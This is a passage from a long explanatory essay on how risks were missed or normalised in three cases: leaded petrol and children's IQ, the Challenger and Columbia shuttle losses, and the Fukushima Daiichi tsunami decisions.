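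In 1965 Patterson published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, in which he distinguished typical levels of lead from natural ones, because a level could be typical simply because everyone was contaminated. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended that the journal print it, because he thought its argument "must be faced and demolished". Later work supported Patterson. He and his colleagues dated layers of Greenland ice to trace the growth of lead in the air, and studied ancient human remains. Needleman and Gee report that Patterson's group concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

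In 1966 Kehoe assured a Senate committee that there was better evidence than ever that no present hazard existed. A week later Patterson told the same senators that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while people released millions of tonnes. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

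Patterson had shown that the lead was not natural, which removed Kehoe's main reason for calling it harmless. Patterson believed the lead was making many people ill, but his measurements could not show that.

### Needleman's study of teeth

Lead stays in the blood for only a few weeks, so a blood test reveals little about a child's exposure years earlier. Teeth store it for much longer. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. He selected 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low tooth lead. Psychologists gave them intelligence tests without knowing which group each child was in. None of the children had obvious symptoms of lead poisoning.

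The study, published in 1979, found an average IQ of 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. A difference remained after Needleman allowed for factors such as the parents' intelligence and education. Teachers had also rated the behaviour of 2,146 children and described more of them as distractible or disorganized at each higher level of lead.

Critics said that Needleman had tested too few of the children, had excluded some for unclear reasons and had not fully separated the effects of lead from those of poverty and upbringing. In 1983 an expert panel convened by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that his work could "neither support nor refute" the claim that low levels of lead harm children. *The great scare about lead*, a hostile blog post, complains that the panel reversed itself under pressure without a satisfactory explanation. The post leaves out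 that Needleman reanalysed his data to answer the objections and still found the effect. The EPA's scientific advisers then accepted his results.

In 1991 the psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared him the next year but found that he had inaccurately described how he selected children, and he later published a correction. Needleman and Gee call the industry's opposition character assassination, but Needleman was not an impartial witness, and some of the criticism of his methods was fair.

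The case no longer depends on his study. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, including Needleman, pooled seven studies that had followed children from infancy in several countries. One was a Cleveland study that Ernhart herself had led. IQ fell by about six points as blood lead rose from less than 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by less over the next 10 micrograms. The first few micrograms seemed to do the most harm, which made it harder to argue that any level was safe.

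### The phase-out

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol before Needleman published, partly for a reason unrelated to children's health. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel.

EPA officials also wanted a limit on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. They proposed one in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that they read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. The EPA issued the final regulation in December 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had never poisoned anyone. They won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the regulation, which ended Kehoe's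 rule for American petrol. The court said that action under the law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

The EPA cut the permitted amount of lead much further in the mid-1980s, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. West Germany had imposed its first limit in 1972, and the European Union banned general sales from 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

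Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by 50 percent and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. The reduction in petrol lead probably caused most of this decline, but some of it came from manufacturers removing lead from paint and food cans. Other countries saw similar falls when they removed lead from petrol.

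### Estimates of the harm

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or about 2.6 points each. People born in the late 1960s had lost about six points on average. More than 170 million people, over half the population, had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children.

These figures are rough estimates. National surveys of blood lead began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from how much leaded petrol Americans had burned. They converted blood lead into lost IQ using results from studies of children, and assumed that the loss was permanent. They also counted all the lead in people's blood, including lead from paint, pipes and food, so not all of the loss is due to petrol. But even if the estimated total is double the true loss, the average American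 lost more than one IQ point.

In 2024 the same three researchers attributed 151 million cases of mental disorder in the United States to lead exposure. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that the published links between lead and mental illness are causal, and the evidence for that is weaker than it is for IQ.

### How the harm stayed hidden

Leaded petrol posed two dangers, and the companies dealt with one of them, the danger to the workers who made tetraethyl lead. DuPont's first process for making it killed workers while the plant produced its first 400,000 pounds. The same plant then made about 1.75 million pounds without a serious accident, according to the company's general manager. Better ventilation, sealed machinery and medical checks made the work much safer, so for factory workers this was largely an absorbed risk.

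The newspapers had written mostly about men in straitjackets, so the fuel seemed safe when those stories stopped. But the end of the factory deaths was no evidence of how small doses would affect a child over ten years. Henderson and Hamilton had warned about that danger, and the government's own committee had asked someone to keep watching for it, but these warnings were missed.

The effect on any one child was also too small to notice, since no parent or teacher can tell that a child with an IQ of 100 would otherwise have had 105. Across a population, though, the same shift is large. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, so if the average drops from 100 to 95, the share of people below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1 percent. To detect this, researchers needed to compare against children with little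 lead in them, and by the 1960s there were hardly any.

The medical definition of elevated blood lead also hid the problem. In the 1960s American health officials set the threshold for children at 60 micrograms per decilitre. They lowered it repeatedly as evidence accumulated, and it has been 3.5 since 2021. The average American child in 1976 had nearly four times that much and counted as healthy.

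## The Space Shuttles Challenger and Columbia

The engineers who worked on the US space shuttle measured the damage to its booster rocket seals, whereas for decades almost nobody measured what leaded petrol did to children. After nearly every flight the engineers took the boosters apart, recorded the damage to a thousandth of an inch and reported it to their managers, but over four years they came to accept it. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In 2003 NASA, the US space agency, lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people after a similar series of decisions about a different part.

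### The joint and its seals

Two solid-fuel boosters, built by Morton Thiokol in Utah, helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, the rim of one segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped groove (the clevis) on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, circled the booster and sealed the gap. Heat-resistant putty lay between them and the burning fuel.

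Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty outwards, compress the air behind it and force the primary O-ring into the gap. If that ring failed to seal, the secondary ring would do the same job. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the design allowed no erosion.

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The tang and clevis bent apart, although the designers had calculated that they would press together. The gap opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, and further tests showed that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He repeated the objection in two memos he drafted for his superiors in 1978 and 1979, and in the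 first he warned of "catastrophic failure". The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found no reply to either memo.

By the end of 1982, Marshall had accepted that the secondary ring was unreliable once the pressure passed 40 percent of its maximum. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA required a backup for such parts, but managers waived this requirement for the joint in March 1983. Several managers later told the Rogers Commission that they had still counted on the secondary ring in all but extreme cases.

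### The record, flight by flight

Before each launch, NASA held a series of Flight Readiness Reviews that began with the contractor and ended at headquarters. An appendix to the report of the Rogers Commission traces what the reviewers heard about the O-rings. The main steps were these, with erosion in thousandths of an inch:

| Flight | Worst damage | Treatment at later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Primary ring eroded by 53 | Nobody raised it before the next flight |
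| 10th, February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded by about 40 | "Acceptable" |
| 12th, August 1984 | Primary ring eroded by 46, with the first soot behind a ring | "Allowable" |
| 15th, January 1985 | Soot past the primary ring in four joints; heat reached a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 17th, April 1985 | Primary ring eroded by 171 and never sealed; secondary ring eroded by 32 | "Closed" after a change to the leak test |
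| 22nd, October 1985 | Primary ring eroded by 75; soot in two other joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |

After the tenth flight, Thiokol calculated that jets of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still sealed. The cut in the test was about 5 percent deeper than the worst predicted erosion. From then on, reviewers mostly asked whether new damage was within limits taken from tests and earlier flights, and no longer discussed the original limit of zero.

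Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later described the margin as much wider. Another test had shown that a ring could lose 125 thousandths of an inch and still seal, while the deepest erosion in a joint between segments was 53 thousandths, so he claimed a factor of about two and a half. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, objected to a similar claim of "a safety factor of three". He gave the example of a bridge designed to hold three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing.

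The seventeenth flight should have ended confidence in the calculation, because the ring in one nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle attaches to the booster, had eroded by nearly twice the predicted maximum. Mulloy explained that the prediction applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one had never sealed. He blamed a leak test too weak to reveal the fault. He also imposed a launch constraint, which required someone to address the problem before each flight, but waived it for each of the six launches before Challenger's last. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint cast doubt on the prediction for the other joints.

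To check the seal, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty. At ignition, hot gas could shoot through these holes onto the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between segments. After technicians raised the test pressure there to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had such damage. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but kept the stronger test, because a weaker test could miss a faulty ring masked by the putty.

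### The cold

The fifteenth flight had taken off in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found grease behind the primary O-ring that hot gas had turned "absolutely jet black". In flight, the O-rings had to seal within a fraction of a second as the joints opened at ignition. Thiokol then imitated this opening by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and pulling the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

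In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering that people could die if April's failure happened again in a joint between segments. Thiokol set up a small team to fix the seals, but its members complained of constant delays. In December the company asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, told the Rogers Commission that he did so because he was asked to.

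On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the launch by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F. Mulloy challenged their analysis and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, voted without the engineers and came back to approve the launch. The Rogers Commission estimated that the joints were at 31°F, just below freezing, at liftoff.

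The managers had looked for a link between temperature and damage only among the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed the link. The rings between segments had heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above.

### Vaughan's explanation

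The Rogers Commission mainly blamed management. It found that managers at Marshall had kept problems from their superiors and that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct, and the Challenger accident seemed to be one. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the three most controversial apparent breaches of the rules to study closely. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. She threw out her hypothesis and began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters since 1977.

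Waiving a safety requirement was routine paperwork at NASA, though an outsider may mistake it for breaking the requirement. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), every part on the shuttle's list of critical items needed a waiver and a written reason for keeping it. The Council's auditors saw little effort to design the dangers out, since the written reasons mostly justified the existing parts.

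Vaughan wrote in her 1996 book on the accident that there had been "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations, no conspiracy" (quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance*, 2017). That may go slightly too far, because the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not told the next level of management about the launch constraint, although NASA's reporting rules required it to. But this lapse came in 1985, after people had been accepting erosion for years, so it cannot explain why they began to accept it.

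In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes the drift to three conditions that reinforced one another, one of which was the order in which information arrived. Many signals were mixed because clean flights followed damaged ones, as the thirteenth and fourteenth followed the twelfth. Others seemed weak because their cause looked unlikely to recur. For example, engineers blamed the soot of January 1985 on the worst cold snap in Florida's history. By late 1985 the signals had become routine, and erosion was so common that it seemed a normal part of how the boosters worked. At each step, people compared the new damage with what they had last accepted, so the standard moved a little further from the original without anyone deciding to abandon it.

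Vaughan calls the second condition a culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money each year and had declared the shuttle operational after four test flights. Managers halted launches for faults they considered an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but they would not delay the schedule for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

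The third condition, structural secrecy, can arise without anyone hiding anything. People throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but those at the top relied on the project engineers' judgment of how serious it was, and reports lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. An 18-page analysis presented at Marshall in February 1985 mentioned the cold, but the one-page version at headquarters omitted it. Safety staff could not correct this because they depended for money and information on the people they were supposed to check.

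Vaughan sees similar normalization of deviance in the Enron fraud and in the spread of drugs in professional sport, and other writers now apply her term to AI agents.

### What 24 safe launches could show

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

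p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

The true rate could have been as high as 11.7 percent, or more than one flight in nine. The rule of three is a simpler calculation that estimates this upper limit as 3/n, which gives 12.5 percent for 24 flights. It works because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is close to 0.05.

NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to support that figure, which would have taken more than 33,000 years at the 1985 pace of nine flights a year.

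In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, which he thought was much closer to experience with other rockets. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so he thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

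The 24 flights could not settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 percent (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if management was right. The safe record therefore favoured management's figure by only about 1.27 to 1, far too little to outweigh the history of other rockets.

By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two shuttles had been lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. With so few losses, the average risk of losing a shuttle on a flight could have been anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 5 percent, a range that includes the engineers' estimate. If management's figure had been correct, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

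Feynman also found standards slipping in the main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. At first, NASA approved a part for only half the time that two samples had run without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. It then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only blades that broke. Because standards slipped outside the booster programme too, it is harder to blame the accident on a few people within it.

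### Why the record did not cover a cold morning

These calculations assume that the next flight will be like the earlier ones. On all the earlier flights, the joints had been between 53°F and 81°F. NASA had never launched at 31°F, so even a thousand safe flights in mild weather would have been little help in estimating the risk that morning. That estimate required knowing how the seals worked and how the cold affected them.

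In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley examined what NASA could have learned from its own data. They used 23 of the 24 earlier flights, since one pair of boosters had been lost at sea. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of O-ring damage changed with temperature, then estimated how likely such damage was to destroy the shuttle. They found at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic failure in the joints between booster segments at 31°F, and about a 2 percent chance if NASA had waited until the temperature reached 60°F.

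The lower figure is more reliable because several earlier flights had launched at around 60°F. For the higher one, the statisticians had to extend their curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. But NASA already had all the data on damage and temperature, so its managers could have seen that the risk rose sharply in the cold.

If the risk was near 13 percent, Challenger was likely to return safely. If it had, NASA could have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time engineers worried about cold weather. Treating that luck as evidence of safety could have made the next decision worse.

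### Foam in place of erosion

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, very hot air flowed through the hole and melted the aluminium inside until the wing failed, according to the investigators' summary published by Spaceflight Now.

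The designers had not expected foam to hit the shuttle, just as they had not expected gas to erode the O-rings. Yet debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and foam had come off on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. The shuttle's fragile heat tiles always needed some repairs after a flight, so technicians replaced the tiles that foam had broken as part of that routine work. Managers called new foam strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience.

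In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the event at a lower level than similar earlier ones. They set a deadline for dealing with it after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. NASA did not test what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

The day after Columbia's launch, engineers who had seen film of foam hitting the wing began studying the strike without waiting for orders. Some asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and told the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. Without pictures, the engineers could not show that the foam had done serious damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that managers before both accidents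 had reversed the usual burden of proof by asking engineers to show that a flight was unsafe.

One important difference between the cases is that worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the O-rings, but investigators found no similar record about the foam. NASA had accepted the foam problem more fully than the O-ring problem. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and wrote its chapter comparing the accidents, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. Still, the decisions the Board documented in the two cases are very similar.

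### Why the reforms did not hold

After 1986, NASA replaced managers, admitted more engineers to the readiness reviews, kept better records of recurring faults and redesigned the booster joint, which never caused another loss. The Rogers Commission had also asked for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each centre kept its own safety staff, still funded by the programmes they were checking.

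Other reforms gradually weakened during the 1990s as the government cut NASA's budget and the agency adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", dismissed safety staff and relied more on contractors. Annual spending on shuttle upgrades fell from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Managers were also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, which left little time to study the foam.

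The long run of safe flights helped justify these cuts. Between the two accidents, the shuttle flew 87 missions without a major incident. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3.4 percent. In 2000 an outside team told NASA to guard against accepting risk "solely because of prior success". In 2001 NASA proposed to spend $1.836 billion on upgrades over five years, but in 2002 it cut the plan by about a third.

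Vaughan argues that the Rogers Commission made another accident more likely by blaming individual managers and their procedures while saying little about the politicians who set NASA's budget and goals. This is plausible but hard to test, since NASA never fully carried out the Commission's advice on safety staff. A properly independent safety office might have questioned the foam strikes even without a better explanation of the Challenger accident.

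Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published around the fortieth anniversary of Challenger's loss, recounts Vaughan's memory of a NASA lunch after the Columbia report. She was nervous because some people at the agency disliked her book. Several people came up to thank her, and one woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

### The objection from hindsight

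After a shuttle has exploded, every decision to accept an anomaly can look reckless. Engineers dealt with many faults on each flight, most of which came to nothing, and they could inspect the seals only after the boosters came back. Vaughan makes this point in Columbia Magazine. Engineers changed something after each problem, and when the shuttle kept returning, they reasonably took this as a sign that the changes worked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly rejected Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because a person who plays Russian roulette knows that he may die, while NASA's managers believed each launch was safe.

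Researchers study organizations that had disasters, and Vaughan admits that less is known about those that began to accept anomalies and then corrected themselves. The two shuttle accidents therefore cannot show how often accepting an anomaly leads to disaster.

The objection is a good reason not to call the managers reckless, but their reasoning was still unsound, and it was possible to see that the calculation had failed without knowing about the explosion. In 1985 they knew that a ring had lost 0.171 inches when the predicted maximum was 0.090. They also had tests showing that cold rubber stayed flat after being compressed, and Boisjoly had warned them in writing that people could die.

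Relaxing a standard can be reasonable, as when the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after specialists understood why the laboratory bacteria were harmless. NASA, however, relaxed its standard because the shuttles had returned, even though it did not understand why the damage varied so much from flight to flight.

NASA showed in July 2005 that it could act on a warning before anyone was hurt. On the first flight after the Columbia accident, a large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle. The crew landed safely, but NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year.

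## Fukushima Daiichi

NASA could examine damaged seals from flight after flight, but the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, ran for 40 years without a serious tsunami. The warning came in 2008, when engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), learned from a calculation that a rare kind of earthquake could send a wave more than 15 metres high towards reactor buildings that stood 10 metres above sea level. Their managers asked for more research. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant, and three of its six reactors melted down.

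### Why the reactors overheated

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying. They give off 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and about half a percent after a day, which was still enough to boil away nearly 20 tonnes of water an hour in Fukushima's reactor 2 or 3. Pumps must keep cooling the fuel, and most need electricity. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over, and batteries run the instruments and valves. If all of these fail, the water boils away and the exposed fuel overheats. Its zirconium casing then reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode, and eventually the fuel melts.

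The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the backup generators started. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. According to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, the water stood 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. It flooded generators, switchboards and some of the batteries. One air-cooled generator on slightly higher ground survived, and staff used it to save reactors 5 and 6. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down over the next few days.

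### Estimates of the wave

When TEPCO built the plant, it cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres to reach firm rock and make seawater easier to pump. Nuclear Engineering International gives the original design height for a tsunami as 3.122 metres, based on the waves from a Chilean earthquake in 1960. TEPCO calculated several more figures before the accident:

| Year | Estimated height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
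|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | Civil engineers' method | Raised pumps, made buildings more watertight |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | Government earthquake assessment | Asked for further study |
| 2008 | About 9 m | Model of a tsunami in the year 869 | Asked for further study |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | Civil engineers' method with newer data | Raised pumps again |

The method behind the lower figures came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Engineers took the worst tsunamis in the historical record, varied the details of the earthquakes that caused them, and designed for the highest wave that resulted. The record showed no great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, so they assumed there would be none. The society later acknowledged that TEPCO had used its method and that critics had blamed its members after the accident.

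In July 2002, however, seismologists at the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion judged that such an earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Three had struck elsewhere along the trench in 400 years. The seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake somewhere on the trench within 30 years at 20 percent, according to the Japanese Association for the Study of Failure. The chance for any one stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima, was about 6 percent.

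A 6 percent chance in 30 years is about one earthquake in 500 years, or 8 percent over a plant's 40-year life. Reactor safety requires much better odds. In a paper on why the accident was preventable, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) calculated that there had been about one major release of radiation worldwide per 7,500 years of reactor operation. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency thought best practice would make releases about 15 times rarer, or less than one in 100,000 years. Even if only one in ten of the feared earthquakes had sent water over the 10-metre ground, floods would have been rare compared with the length of a manager's career but some 20 times more frequent than the standard the plant was supposed to meet.

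### The decision to wait

In *TEPCO and its governance*, the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama (2026) reconstructs the decision from court testimony. In 2006 Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake rules, which covered even very unlikely tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around the end of 2007 that they would have to use the 2002 government assessment. When the 15.7-metre result arrived the next spring, they began planning a seawall and a breakwater.

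Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, told prosecutors that he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to prepare for. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and would keep the old design height until the society answered. Makoto Takao, who led the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart". Takao's manager saw the decision as "buying time".

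The engineers tried again in 2009, proposing a joint team to look for other protective measures. A colleague objected that busy manufacturers could hardly work on the problem without a settled water level, which was missing only because Muto had sent the question out for study.

TEPCO's request for a second opinion on an expensive project could have been sensible, but while it waited, the company kept a design height that its own specialists considered too low. When biologists asked for more research on recombinant DNA in 1975, they kept strict precautions in place until they had the results. Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that TEPCO's managers had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the specialists. The company also had a financial motive to avoid more work, since an earthquake in 2007 had shut all seven reactors at its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

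On 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked government officials to soften the wording of a new edition of the earthquake assessment. It gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

### Power cuts that nobody planned for

The flood would have done far less harm if the reactors had kept some electricity. In its 1990 guidelines, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told companies not to plan for a long loss of all mains and generator power, because repairs to the lines or generators could be expected. Companies prepared for an outage of about 30 minutes. At Fukushima, workers needed nine days to restore outside power to the first of the damaged reactors.

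The guidelines made sense only if generators failed independently. Suppose each of two generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if both generators are in basements near the sea, one flood can disable them together, and the chance of losing both is at least the chance of such a flood.

The Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC (2012), found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that water above ground level could cut off all power. NISA also knew about emergency cooling measures that American regulators had required after the September 11 attacks, but did not pass them on to Japanese companies.

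### The safety myth

Several inquiries blamed the "safety myth", the belief that Japan's nuclear plants were completely safe. After an American bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, more than 30 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons. This opposition made nuclear power hard to introduce, so industry and government ran campaigns that promised complete safety. *The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) describes how the promise discouraged companies from strengthening plants or rehearsing serious accidents. Doing so would have meant admitting that the plants had not been perfectly safe before, and the companies feared that the public would then turn against nuclear power.

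In 2012 a reform group inside TEPCO admitted that the company had worried that new measures against severe accidents would make people doubt the existing plants. Rappler reported that a government-appointed inquiry found companies and officials were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety". The way Japan regulated reactors may have made this worse. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) compares it to homework, in which the regulator sets tasks and a company that passes may call its plant safe. Such a company has little reason to look for dangers outside those tasks.

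Despite the myth, TEPCO raised its pumps in 2002 and 2009. The myth mattered most for large, visible works such as a seawall. According to Benedict, one TEPCO manager said that if the company spoiled the scenery for safety, the neighbours might start asking questions.

People around the plants had grown calmer partly because companies had promised them there was nothing to fear. Japan's reactors had also never had a meltdown. Many took this as proof of safety, but it was weak evidence, as the shuttle's 24 safe flights had been.

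### Onagawa and Tokai

The Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. All three of its reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter there. In the late 1960s its planners had estimated from the records that a tsunami might reach about 3 metres, close to TEPCO's figure. But Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president who knew of the great tsunami of 869, pressed for much higher ground, and the company built the plant at 14.8 metres.

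Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the tsunami. Water still got into one basement through an opening for a tide gauge, but one of the five power lines to the plant survived.

The Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, narrowly avoided an accident. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. It finished the wall in September 2010, six months before a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived. Workers had not sealed every gap, so the plant lost one of its three generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. The company had also used the 2002 government assessment that TEPCO set aside, and had begun to build embankments and waterproof its buildings.

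Neither company predicted the 2011 earthquake. Tohoku Electric allowed for waves that were not in the records, and Japan Atomic Power acted on an estimate that might have turned out too high.

### Whether TEPCO could have foreseen it

NAIIC called the accident "profoundly manmade" and concluded that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. TEPCO still argues that its precautions were reasonable given what scientists knew, and Japanese courts have mostly sided with its executives.

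Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three executives, including Muto, over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro in March 2025, ending the only criminal trial over the accident, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). The third defendant had died. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, a court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the judges did not think the 2002 assessment made the tsunami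 foreseeable.

The executives had some good arguments. The government's seismologists had graded their confidence in the 2002 forecast as fairly low, and another government council had left it out of its disaster planning. The 2011 earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, was far stronger than the one forecast. In the 2008 calculation, the highest water came from the south, but the 2011 tsunami came mainly from the east, so a wall designed from the calculation might not have stopped it. Benedict writes that higher walls would have taken about four years to build, so work begun in the summer of 2008 would not have been finished in time.

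These arguments are strongest against the claim that TEPCO should have built a wall. The company could have seen that water might rise above 10 metres without knowing the size of the earthquake or the direction of the wave. It could have sealed the generator rooms or kept spare power supplies on the hill behind the plant, and either measure would probably have taken much less than four years.

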